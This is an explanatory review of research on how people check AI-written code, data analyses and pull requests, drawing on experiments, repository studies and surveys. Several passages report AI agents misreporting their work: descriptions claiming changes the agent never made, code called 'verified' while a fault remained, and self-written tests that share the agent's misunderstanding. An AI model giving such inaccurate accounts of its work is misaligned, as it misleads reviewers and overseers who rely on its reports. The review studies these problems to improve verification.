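Part of the benefit came from having fewer programs to judge, because people who answered the tests correctly had only three or four left. But this can't explain the whole gain, because going from five programs to three would only raise the chance of guessing correctly from a fifth to a third.

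People found it easier to recognise a correct output than to produce one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everybody who saw a test with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the AI had proposed 3, some people might have approved that too.

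In another task, however, both of the AI's tests had the wrong expected result. One treated "Hello_world" as if it contained only lowercase letters. Everyone asked to approve or reject these tests rejected them.

A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting people skip a test when they are unsure. They also ran a larger trial with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one set of short problems, an older OpenAI model's code was right 48% of the time without any tests. With TiCoder, the top-ranked program was right 68% of the time after one answer and 82% after five. Real users would make mistakes, so these figures are an upper bound.

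A test of one example is probably easier to judge than the general assertions in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, but it covers less. Approving the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 doesn't settle what the program should do with an empty list.

### When the same AI writes the code and the tests

Many coding agents write their own tests and report that the code passed. If an agent misunderstood the request, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding, as may its explanation of the code.

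Suppose the school requires pupils to be at least six when they enrol, but the AI takes this to mean six on the day the teacher enters the record. It writes one test to check that the app rejects a child who is five today, and another to check that it accepts a child who is seven. Both tests pass, but the app will also accept a child who enrolled last September at five and has since turned six. A teacher who knew the rule might think of this case, but the AI has no reason to test it, because under its reading of the rule the app should accept that child.

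Passing a test is still some evidence that a program works, but how much depends on whether the test would have caught the likely faults. Suppose ten of 100 programs misinterpret the request. If somebody who understands the request writes tests that catch eight of the ten, two of the 92 programs that pass are faulty, or about 2%. If the AI's own tests catch only three, seven of the 97 that pass are faulty, or about 7%, though the result is still reported as "all tests passed".

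TiCoder relies on a person to supply the right answer, which helps only if the person is asked the relevant question. If every candidate program contains the same misunderstanding, they all give the same output, so every test scores 0 and the scores give no basis for choosing which one to ask about. Fakhoury and colleagues compare TiCoder with an earlier method, CodeT, which favors programs and tests that agree with each other. They argue that this agreement gives the user no more reason to trust the code, because the user has not confirmed any of the tests.

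The TiCoder experiment shows that AI-written tests can be wrong, but it didn't measure how often the tests and the code share a mistake. The school app is a closer example. Google AI Studio tests its code automatically, and the message with the second version described the changes as verified, but the birth date fault was still there. This is only one case, and the tests may have missed the fault for a reason other than a misunderstanding.

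More independent tests could come from examples the user wrote before seeing the program, or from someone who has read the request but not the code.

### Checking a data analysis

An AI's data analysis can look finished even when the calculation is wrong. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu and colleagues (2023) observed how 22 analysts checked analyses produced by an AI. The analysts sometimes focused on the procedure, asking what the AI had done, and sometimes on the data, asking whether it made sense.

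Analysts could combine checks of the procedure and the data. Gu and colleagues describe one sequence in which the analyst starts with the procedure, uses some of the data to understand it, notices a problem in the code, and then confirms the error in the resulting data. The study shows how analysts work but doesn't report how often they catch errors.

The dog task in the experiment by Ferdowsi and colleagues shows why the procedure matters. Participants had to fill in missing values with the average for dogs in the same size category. Suppose two small dogs weigh 4 and 6 kg, a third small dog's weight is missing, and two large dogs weigh 30 and 34 kg. The missing value should be 5 kg, but a program that uses the average of all the dogs fills in 18.5 kg, which raises the average for small dogs from 5 to 9.5 kg. The finished table has no gaps or error messages, and 9.5 kg is a believable weight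 for a small dog.

Five of the eight people with the live display added their own calculations to check their results, such as averaging particular cells and comparing the answer with the table. Checks like these are useful because they don't rely on the AI's code. In the case of the small dogs, a minute of arithmetic would expose the error.

Some of the tables in the school app were misleading too. In two financial queries, the data began with a column of internal ID numbers that had no heading, so every heading was one column too far to the left. A reader would notice a town's name under a heading for money, but might not notice a sum of money under the heading for a different sum.

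Another query was supposed to list pupils who hadn't paid for their trips on time, but it listed everyone who had signed up. Anyone who counted the rows would have greatly overestimated the number of unpaid fees, though a column did show each pupil's payment status. Mancas and Mancas found these faults by comparing the tables with what the teacher had asked for. In the spreadsheet experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI made a similar mistake about Super Bowls in New Orleans. Its figure looked reasonable but was the answer to a different question.

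### Judging an app only by using it

People who can't read code have to judge an AI-made app mainly by trying it. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) put 100 university students in roughly this position. The students tried sample web apps, such as a meal planner, and then asked an AI to copy or extend them. They could use the resulting apps and request changes, but never saw the code.

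One of the researchers then scored each app on how well its features worked, without knowing who had made it. The average was 0.45 out of 1, and the best student averaged 0.83 over the three tasks. The scores don't measure how well the students judged their apps, because a student might have noticed a missing feature but run out of time, or failed to describe it clearly enough for the AI to add it.

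Students who knew more computer science did better (a correlation of 0.39), as did those who wrote better essays (0.29). After the researchers allowed for general reasoning ability, the correlation with computer science was still significant (0.28), but the one with writing fell to 0.19 and could be due to chance. Nobody could see the code, so if knowing computer science helped, it must have helped with something other than reading code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that it may help people break a problem into parts or describe it precisely. It may also help them think of things to try in the finished app.

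All the students had taken an introductory computing course and had used AI for programming before. People without that background might do worse, although the students were under more time pressure than someone making an app for themselves.

The teacher who commissioned the school app is a better example of someone with no programming background. The teacher tested how the app behaved, while the co-author, a database specialist, tested the design of the database and its queries. Together they spent more than 24 hours, about 200 times as long as the AI had taken to build the first version. After several rounds of reporting faults, they had a version they describe as free of bugs, though testing can show only that they found no more.

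The teacher was already skilled at using database programs and had written most of the specification, so the rules to test were clear. Many people start with a one-line request and discover what they want by using the result, so they have no list of rules to check.

People can also overlook features of an app. In a pilot for the experiment by Thorgeirsson and colleagues, some students didn't notice features of the sample apps that they were supposed to copy. The researchers added a counter showing how many features each student had tried, and in 297 of 300 cases in the main experiment, students tried every feature before submitting their work. Someone with a newly generated app would have to make their own list of features, for instance by going through the original request sentence by sentence.

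## Project records: how AI-written changes are reviewed at work

In a shared project, a coding agent's work usually arrives as a pull request, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. Many projects make these decisions publicly on GitHub, a website that hosts code, so researchers can study thousands of them.

### What a pull request records

Suppose a coding agent adds reminders to an open-source to-do app. Its pull request contains a description, often written by the agent, and a diff of the changed lines. Reviewers can comment on the change as a whole or on particular lines, ask for revisions, or approve it. GitHub keeps the comments, who wrote them and when, any later revisions, and the final decision.

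These records don't show whether anybody read the code. A maintainer who studies the diff for an hour and merges it without comment may leave the same record as one who never opened it. The developer who gave the agent the task may also have checked the result before the pull request was opened. Waiting times are a poor guide to effort, because a change that waited ten hours may have had only ten minutes of review.

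The record can also be wrong about who wrote the code. If a developer generates code with an AI and submits it under their own name, a researcher may count it as human-written, which makes comparisons of human and AI code less reliable.

### Who reviews

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by AI agents and by people in the same projects. Of the agents' pull requests that had any review, 57.63% were reviewed only by AI agents and 8.08% only by humans. For pull requests by people, the figures were 52.93% and 25.21%.

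Those percentages leave out pull requests without a review. Including them gives a different picture:

| Recorded reviews | 9,616 pull requests by agents | 5,574 pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only from AI agents | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only from humans | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| From both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

The last two rows add up to about 30% for changes written by agents and 31% for changes written by people. Humans left a visible trace about equally often on both, so the table doesn't show that they neglect agents' work in particular. An AI reviewer was more often present alongside them on agents' changes.

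Of the comments people left on agents' pull requests, 26% were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on pull requests by people. Duma and colleagues excluded these instructions and other automated commands, but counted every other comment by a person as human review, even a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). They counted pull requests with no comments as unreviewed, though a maintainer may have approved some of them without commenting.

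The agents' pull requests came from AIDev, a large public collection of work by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Several other studies use the same 33,596 pull requests from its more popular projects, so their results are not independent. Across that whole set, 61% of pull requests had no recorded review. AIDev first appeared in 2025, so its agents are older than those in use in late 2026.

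Accepted changes often have no comments either. According to *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents (22%) had review comments. These had 9,403 comments in all, but 2,735 were left after the researchers removed comments that were from bots, not in English, or without real content, such as a thumbs-up.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. As the projects produced more code, people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer on code from accounts that run fleets of agents. Fewer comments could mean that people read the code less carefully or that more of it was routine.

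### What reviewers ask for

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 projects. Conversations averaged 1.76 comments when people reviewed human-written code and 11.8% more, or about a fifth of a comment, when they reviewed an AI agent's code.

Some of the extra comments are replies from the agent. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent agreed and only later said it couldn't open one.

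Human reviews of human-written code led directly to a related change in 47.6% of conversations, compared with 17.5% for agent-written code. The 17.5% figure understates how productive the reviews of agents' code were, because two-thirds of those conversations continued and some led to a change later. Zhong and colleagues also counted a change only if the project merged the pull request, so rejecting more agent pull requests would lower the figure however useful the reviews were.

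AI reviewers made 88,011 concrete suggestions and people made 25,673, but projects adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones. That is about 14,500 adopted suggestions from each, but the projects also had to pass over more than 73,000 AI suggestions. An AI review is not always a second opinion, because in 94% of the conversations where AI agents reviewed agent-written code, an agent was reviewing its own work.

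Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, sorted 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests by topic:

| Topic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| What the code does and how | 38.5% |
| Simplifying or restructuring it | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing changes | 10% |
| Security | 2.9% |

A language model chose the topics and agreed with a human on 79% of a test sample. Haider and Zimmermann don't mention removing comments by AI reviewers, so the list may partly reflect what those reviewers look for.

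Security was the main topic in 5.6% of rejected pull requests and 3.1% of accepted ones. Documentation was the main topic in 6.4% of rejected pull requests and 12.5% of accepted ones, perhaps because reviewers who ask for better documentation have already decided that the code is worth keeping. The small share of comments about security could mean that agents' changes rarely had security faults or that reviewers rarely noticed them.

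Some review comments depend on knowledge that isn't in the diff. In one project, an agent updated a guide to evaluating data, and a reviewer pointed out that people more often use a different function, which already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that at least 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. Such comments were more common in larger projects, and the pattern was similar for pull requests by people. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's automatic method misses many references.

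### Who bears the cost

An agent can save time for the person who submits a change while making more work for the person who reviews it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which surveyed practitioners, distinguishes a change's correctness from its reviewability, meaning whether it comes with enough context and evidence for a reviewer to use their time well. Reviewers may struggle with a correct change if nobody explains its purpose or how it was tested. An author can also make an unfinished change easy to review by saying what is missing.

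A contributor to the to-do app might list the time zones in which they tested reminders and what happened in each, and a reviewer could repeat two or three of those tests. Without the list, the reviewer has to think of the tests first. The paper calls this leftover work "reviewability debt".

Newcomers may be worse off too. The paper cites a study by Afroz and colleagues, who followed 294 projects and found that people who contributed only once had their work merged 18% less often than expected. The result depends on how accurately the study estimated what would have happened otherwise. But it makes sense that reviewers who are short of time would be less patient with strangers.

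Hora and Robbes, also cited there, found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 very popular projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

A description is the first evaluation aid most reviewers see, and it can be wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests from AIDev. They gave each description a score from 0 to 1:

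score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

"Scope" measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. "Files" measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, are among those that changed. "Task" measures whether the description's wording fits the type of work, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues flagged every description that scored below 0.61.

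The weights and the threshold determine what the method can find. If an agent claims to have added tests but changed no test files, its "files" score could be 0. The total would then be at most 0.60, even with full scores on the other two measures, so the method would flag the description. A description that scores 0 only on scope or only on task can still total up to 0.70, which is above the threshold, so the method may not flag it.

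A false description can still score 1, because the method compares the description with the outline of the change and doesn't test what the code does. For example, suppose an agent says that reminders now work in every time zone. If it changes the right files and writes a description of a suitable length, the score will be high even if reminders arrive an hour late in half the world.

The method flagged 406 descriptions, or 1.7%. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. Of those the method flagged, 74% were clear mismatches. Its recall was 0.548, meaning it missed nearly half of the clear mismatches.

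If these rates held for the whole collection, it would contain about 550 real mismatches, or 2.4% of all the pull requests, and about 300 of them would be among the 406 flagged descriptions. The true total may be higher, for two reasons. The researchers drew the sample of 600 from every range of scores, so it probably contains too few high-scoring descriptions, which is where the missed mismatches lie. They also counted partial mismatches as matches.

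Gong and colleagues took 432 pull requests that they had judged partly or clearly mismatched and sorted them by type of mismatch. In the most common type, at 45.4%, the description included changes the agent hadn't made. In 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was incomplete or standard filler text.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with flagged descriptions and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues conclude that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in AI agents, but the breakdown by agent suggests a more ordinary explanation for much of the gap.

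### The result without Copilot

GitHub Copilot supplied 234 of the 406 flagged cases, and projects accepted only eight of those. The last row of this table leaves Copilot out:

| Agent | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
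| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All five | 406 | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| All except Copilot | 172 | 62.2% | 82.5% |

Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. If projects had accepted each agent's flagged pull requests as often as its unflagged ones, they would have accepted about 281 of the 406. They accepted 115, a shortfall of 166, and Copilot accounts for 131 of those.

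Many of Copilot's flagged pull requests may have been unfinished. Of its mismatches, 74% were claims about changes it hadn't made. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it" or "[WIP]" (work in progress). Maintainers would have no reason to merge an empty pull request, even if they trusted the agent.

A gap of 20 points is still substantial. Most of the remaining cases come from Codex, whose gap is statistically significant, while the gaps for Cursor, Devin and Claude Code are not. The association remained after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, so some agents being less popular doesn't fully explain it. But those adjustments don't show whether the agent had finished the work.

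The reviewers' behaviour doesn't suggest long struggles with misleading text either. Flagged pull requests had fewer comments than others (0.37 against 0.64 on average) and fewer reviews. Flagged pull requests that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 for other merged pull requests. However, the breakdown by agent, which covers 112 of the 115 flagged merges, gives an average of about 34 hours. If the three missing merges explain the difference, they averaged more than a month. Gong and colleagues describe the extra time as wasted, but most of it was probably spent waiting.

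Projects merged 62% of the changes whose descriptions the method had flagged. About a quarter of the flags were false alarms. If projects accepted those at the normal rate of 82.5%, they accepted about 55% of the real mismatches. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches and decided that the code was good anyway, or they may never have noticed. The second explanation is plausible because an incomplete comment made programmers more confident in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues.

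### Descriptions with headings and lists

The layout of a description might matter as well as its accuracy. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared the five agents in AIDev and reported that more structured descriptions were associated with faster reviewer responses and faster decisions. Codex, the only agent that often used headings and lists, had the highest merge rate, at 82.6%, while Copilot had the lowest, at 43.0%.

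This is in effect a comparison of five agents, which differ in much more than the layout of their descriptions. Codex also made smaller changes in fewer steps. Devin's pull requests got quick first responses too, although its descriptions had little structure. Differences between agents accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how soon the first comment arrived.

The time to a decision varied much more, from a median of 13 hours for Copilot to 0.02 hours, or just over a minute, for Codex. A minute is hardly long enough to read a description and check a change against it, so many Codex users had probably already looked at the work, or decided to trust it, before they opened the pull request.

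Neither study can show that descriptions cause acceptance, and Watanabe and colleagues say that their results are not causal. An agent that fails halfway through a task may leave both a false description and code that nobody wants, while an easy task may produce both a tidy description and a quick decision. An experiment could isolate the effect of the description by showing different reviewers the same code with an accurate description, an inaccurate one, or one with the same facts in a different layout.

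### Would a maintainer merge it?

Researchers can also ask maintainers to judge changes under controlled conditions. In a METR study, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes on GitHub without knowing who or what had written them. The study found that maintainers would turn down about half of the AI changes that pass a benchmark's tests.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% but rated the changes 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so the rejections seem to reflect differences of opinion about finishing touches more than serious faults.

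METR used the 68% as the baseline for the AI results. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The agents scored 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests before this adjustment, and about 24 points lower after it. Because the baseline comes from only 47 human changes, its true value could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so it is more certain that a gap remains after the adjustment than how large it is.

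The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others because they broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem, even though they passed the tests. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in code quality.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular solution, so a different but equally good one may fail. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of nearly one in five.

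FrontierCode is a benchmark meant to capture maintainers' standards in advance. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, turning their judgement into a list of criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Some criteria are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The others, such as readability, add weighted points to the score. Programs check most criteria, for instance by running an agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. A language model judges the less definite ones.

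One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, so a user running the program would not have noticed. The maintainer had made this a blocker because if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there.

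Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug may also have to find and fix the same bug elsewhere in the code.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
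| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A score of 45.5% can understate the share of solutions that maintainers would merge. A solution that passes every blocker but misses some other criteria scores less than 100%, so the share that passes must be at least as high as the score. If passing solutions averaged 85%, for example, about 54% of all solutions would pass. The best current models still fail many tasks by these standards. As in METR's study, they get only one attempt, and the requests are deliberately short.

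### What acceptance measures

Merging a change shows that someone was willing to have it in the project, which is only partly a judgement that it is correct. When Cognition audited the tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, which came from well-run projects with expert maintainers, the reference solution ended up different from the change the project had merged in 80% of cases. The audits often found cases that the merged code didn't handle, and one found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project.

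Some faults are found only in later pull requests. Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, found that other changes later referenced 4.2% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev. Of the 125 references by people that they examined, 41% were made to correct the agent's work, mostly by fixing or reverting it. The 4.2% is not an error rate, because many of the later changes build on sound work, and a developer can fix a fault without mentioning where it came from.

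A rejection is just as ambiguous. Farrag cites work by Ehsani and colleagues, who read rejected agent pull requests and found that most were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or a build or test failed. Only a failed build or test is much evidence about the code. Convenience probably affects acceptance too. In the data from Gong and colleagues, projects accepted 90% of documentation changes with unflagged descriptions but only 74% of bug fixes. A wrong sentence in a guide is easier to spot than a wrong fix, and usually does less harm.

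A high acceptance rate can be a sign of poor checking. In the earlier example, the careless user accepted all 100 programs, including the ten faulty ones, while the careful user accepted 82, of which only two were faulty. If these were two projects, someone who saw only their acceptance rates would think the careless one was getting better code.

Acceptance may also reflect trust in whoever sent the change. Such trust can be reasonable, since a regular contributor will probably be around to fix problems, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the code. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, the work would stop until they could.

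Measuring how often reviewers at work miss faults requires knowing where the faults are. Bodkin and colleagues describe two proposals by Chan and colleagues that would help with this. An organisation could trace known defects back to see who or what had reviewed them, though this leaves out defects that nobody has found. It could also have an AI try to sabotage some of the work and see whether the usual checks catch it. Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with automated checks, but the same exercise with human reviewers would give a detection rate for real projects.

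## Surveys and interviews: how people say they check

The record of a pull request rarely shows whether anyone read the code, or why they stopped reading. Researchers can ask people directly, but people report only what they remember and are willing to share.

### Researchers who program

Gabrielle O'Brien, Reed Milewicz and Nasir Eisty analysed 527 written accounts by researchers who program as part of their work in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (September 2026). They collected the accounts in July and August 2025. Nearly all the respondents were in the United States, mostly at universities, and student research assistants were the largest group. The typical respondent had programmed for six years and mainly used ChatGPT.

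Each respondent described one recent task and answered three open questions about what they were trying to achieve, how they used the AI, and how they decided that its output was acceptable. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could do the task alone, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate the result.

O'Brien drafted a list of categories from 106 randomly chosen accounts. All three researchers then sorted two more batches of 25, discussing disagreements after each, and reached an agreement of 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha. O'Brien sorted most of the rest alone. The team set aside 21 accounts as too vague, leaving 506.

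The researchers counted a check only if the respondent explicitly mentioned it. They took "I tested it" to mean that somebody had run the code. They recorded automated tests only when respondents mentioned something like unit tests, which are small programs that check parts of the code and can be run again after every change.

| How respondents judged the output | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
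| Inspected the results, such as a table | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used knowledge of their field, or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

About 44% of the accounts mentioned more than one method. This understates how many people used more than one, because a person who wrote only that they had looked at a plot must also have run the code that drew it.

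The last two figures are lower than the respondents' general habits would suggest. Elsewhere in the survey, 29% said they used unit tests at least half the time, and 34% said the same of code review. Perhaps they saved these methods for bigger jobs than the one they described, or didn't think to mention them. Some may also have overstated their habits, which is easier to do when answering a general question than when describing a specific occasion.

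How people checked the result depended on the task. Of 100 people who had asked for a plot, 56 judged it by looking at it. Of 88 who had asked for help with a bug, 31 mentioned only running the code, compared with seven of 59 who had asked for help with mathematical and scientific computing. A disappearing error message is weak evidence that a bug is fixed, because the change may have removed the message without fixing the cause. O'Brien and colleagues say the accounts can't show how often this happened.

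People's confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to which methods they reported or how many they used. People were more confident if they trusted the AI to do the task (a correlation of 0.33) or trusted themselves to do it (0.30). These two kinds of trust were unrelated, and together they account for about a fifth of the variation in confidence. Some respondents may have trusted the AI instead of checking its work. Or the short written answers may have left out the checks that made people confident.

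Respondents with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more. But both groups described much the same ways of checking.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Running a program is a good check if the user knows what should happen. Somebody who adds three tasks to a to-do app expects to see three tasks. But scientists often write programs to explore new data or simulate things that nobody can observe directly, so they run the program because they don't know the answer. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any source of correct answers.

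Scientists can partly get around the problem by testing code on cases with known answers. One respondent made two small data files for which the right result was obvious and ran the code on those first. Another used a small dataset whose result they already knew, and a third calculated a few electrical currents by hand.

Suppose an AI writes a program that simulates how heat spreads through an oddly shaped metal plate. Nobody can look up the correct temperature at every point. But if the whole plate starts at 20°C and no heat gets in or out, it must stay at 20°C, so a program that lets it drift to 23°C is wrong. A program that passes this test could still use the wrong figure for how well the metal conducts heat, because a plate at an even temperature stays that way whatever the metal.

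O'Brien and colleagues think a check's formality matters less than whether it brings in evidence from outside the exchange with the AI. Running the code or asking the same AI to explain it brings in no outside evidence. A hand calculation, a published result or a colleague's opinion is at least partly independent.

Respondents also asked whether a result looked reasonable to someone who knew the field. This check can catch absurd results with almost no effort, but it misses wrong results of a believable size. It can also lead people to reject a surprising result that is a real discovery.

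### What professional developers mean by reviewing

*Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2023) gives an early account of how programmers check generated code. According to a summary in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026), programmers read the code, ran it, checked documentation, or relied on automatic checks in their editor, such as a warning that the code treats text as a number. They also used "pattern matching", or recognising code that looks right.

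Barke and colleagues found that programmers checked the AI's code differently depending on what they wanted from it. Sometimes they already had the code in mind and used the AI to type it faster, and sometimes they were looking for an approach. A programmer who knows which line should come next can compare it with the suggestion at a glance, but one who is still looking for an approach has nothing to compare it with.

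That study was about an assistant that suggested code for a person to accept or reject. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied agents in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. They watched 13 developers work for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers chose, interviewed them, and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years' professional experience. "Vibe" refers to vibe coding, which means building software by conversation with an AI, often without reading the code.

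Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code but watched what the agent did and what the program produced. One of them used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program as it runs, to track down a fault. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations.

The nine who reviewed everything were working on familiar tasks, although the paper elsewhere lists one of them as working outside their field. The developers therefore read the code most closely where they were best able to spot mistakes. On unfamiliar tasks they relied more on the program's visible behaviour, which can hide faults they would be less likely to anticipate.

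Because the sample was only 13 people, the true share of experienced developers who review every change could be anywhere from about 39% to 91%. Being watched may also have made the 13 more careful than usual. Developers in the Vibe-GUIDE experiment admitted accepting some changes without checking them.

The developers also limited how much they had to check at once. Two had plans of 70 steps or more, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. This is a sensible way to keep reviewing manageable, though it gives up some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

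"Reviewing" can mean very different amounts of reading. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) analysed more than eight hours of video of four experienced programmers building software with AI and talking about what they were doing. All of them reviewed the code, but they mostly skimmed it. They looked at how much of the diff was red (deleted) or green (added), picked out familiar names, and read the AI's comments. One accepted a large number of changes within two seconds.

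A specialist may quickly see that a change is in the right file and calls the right function. But a reversed comparison or a missing condition is harder to spot, because it hardly changes how a diff looks and the comments may describe what the code should have done. Sarkar and Drosos didn't count missed faults, so we can't tell from the videos how much the programmers overlooked by skimming. The programmers may also have skimmed more than usual to keep their viewers watching.

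### People who may not be able to read the code

In *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe collected reports of vibe coding from 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources. They found 132 passages about checking:

| What the passage described | Share |
|---|---|
| Skipping tests and review | 36% |
| Testing or editing by hand | 29% |
| Trusting the code without checking | 18% |
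| Asking the AI to check its own work | 10% |
| Other practices, such as sending errors back to the AI | 7% |

These are shares of passages, not people, and one article could supply several. Some authors also described what other people did. The selection rules may have made careless checking look more common than it is. Sources had to show signs of vibe coding, which could include minimal testing, and the researchers excluded experienced developers who supervised the AI closely and skipped no checks. The table therefore shows the variety of habits better than how common each one is.

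Studies also define checking differently. Fawzy and colleagues counted people as skipping checks if they relied only on the program running without errors, while O'Brien and colleagues counted running the code as a way of checking it. Someone who only ran the code could therefore count as checking in the second study but not in the first.

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who said they did vibe coding. A third were professional developers, a third were novices who had done some coursework or small projects, and a third had no programming training. The three groups had similar opinions of the code, and all recognised that it could be flawed.

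They differed in what they did about it. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked had no training. People with less experience were also more likely to respond to an error by asking the AI again, and more often had trouble understanding the code when something went wrong. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would probably do little for them, because they already know that and need a check they can carry out.

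With 54 professionals, the 45% could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The groups also overlap. Of 96 people who had classified themselves four weeks earlier, 25 now chose a different group, mostly "novice". This overlap would normally make the differences between groups look smaller.

This survey seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who found that experience made little difference to how people checked. One possible reason is that everyone in their study could program to some extent. A graduate student with two years of Python and a professor with 20 can both run a script and read it, though perhaps not equally well, while a person who has never programmed may only be able to try the result. The scientists also each described only one task, which is a rough measure of their habits.

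The 54 professionals who said they did vibe coding do not prove the title of Huang and colleagues' paper wrong either, because the same developer may read every change to a payment system and none of the code for a weekend game. One developer in the paper's survey said that an AI could efficiently "vibe code" a prototype of about 2,000 lines.

### Office work and design

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people in many occupations who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks, such as writing a letter or making an image, and said they had thought critically in 555 of them (59%). Critical thinking included planning the request as well as judging the answer, so the 59% is not the share of outputs they checked.

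In describing how they judged answers, 125 people mentioned definite criteria, such as whether a document met a client's requirements. Another 114 compared the information with outside sources, but only 23 mentioned looking up the references the AI had given. Looser standards, such as whether a suggestion would work in practice, were used by 77 people. For example, a social care worker asked whether organisations would have the money and equipment to follow the AI's advice.

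People who were more confident in the AI were less likely to report thinking critically, and people who were more confident in themselves were more likely to. These correlations have several possible explanations. For example, people may trust an AI with easy tasks that need little thought. Lee and colleagues explained critical thinking to participants beforehand, with examples such as checking the tone of an email. This made the question clearer but may have encouraged participants to report more critical thinking.

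One participant, a teacher, asked for a picture about washing hands and noticed that it had no soap dispensers. The picture was easy to see, but the teacher had to remember what should be in it. This is harder for designers, because they usually judge work for a client or user whose needs aren't visible in the picture.

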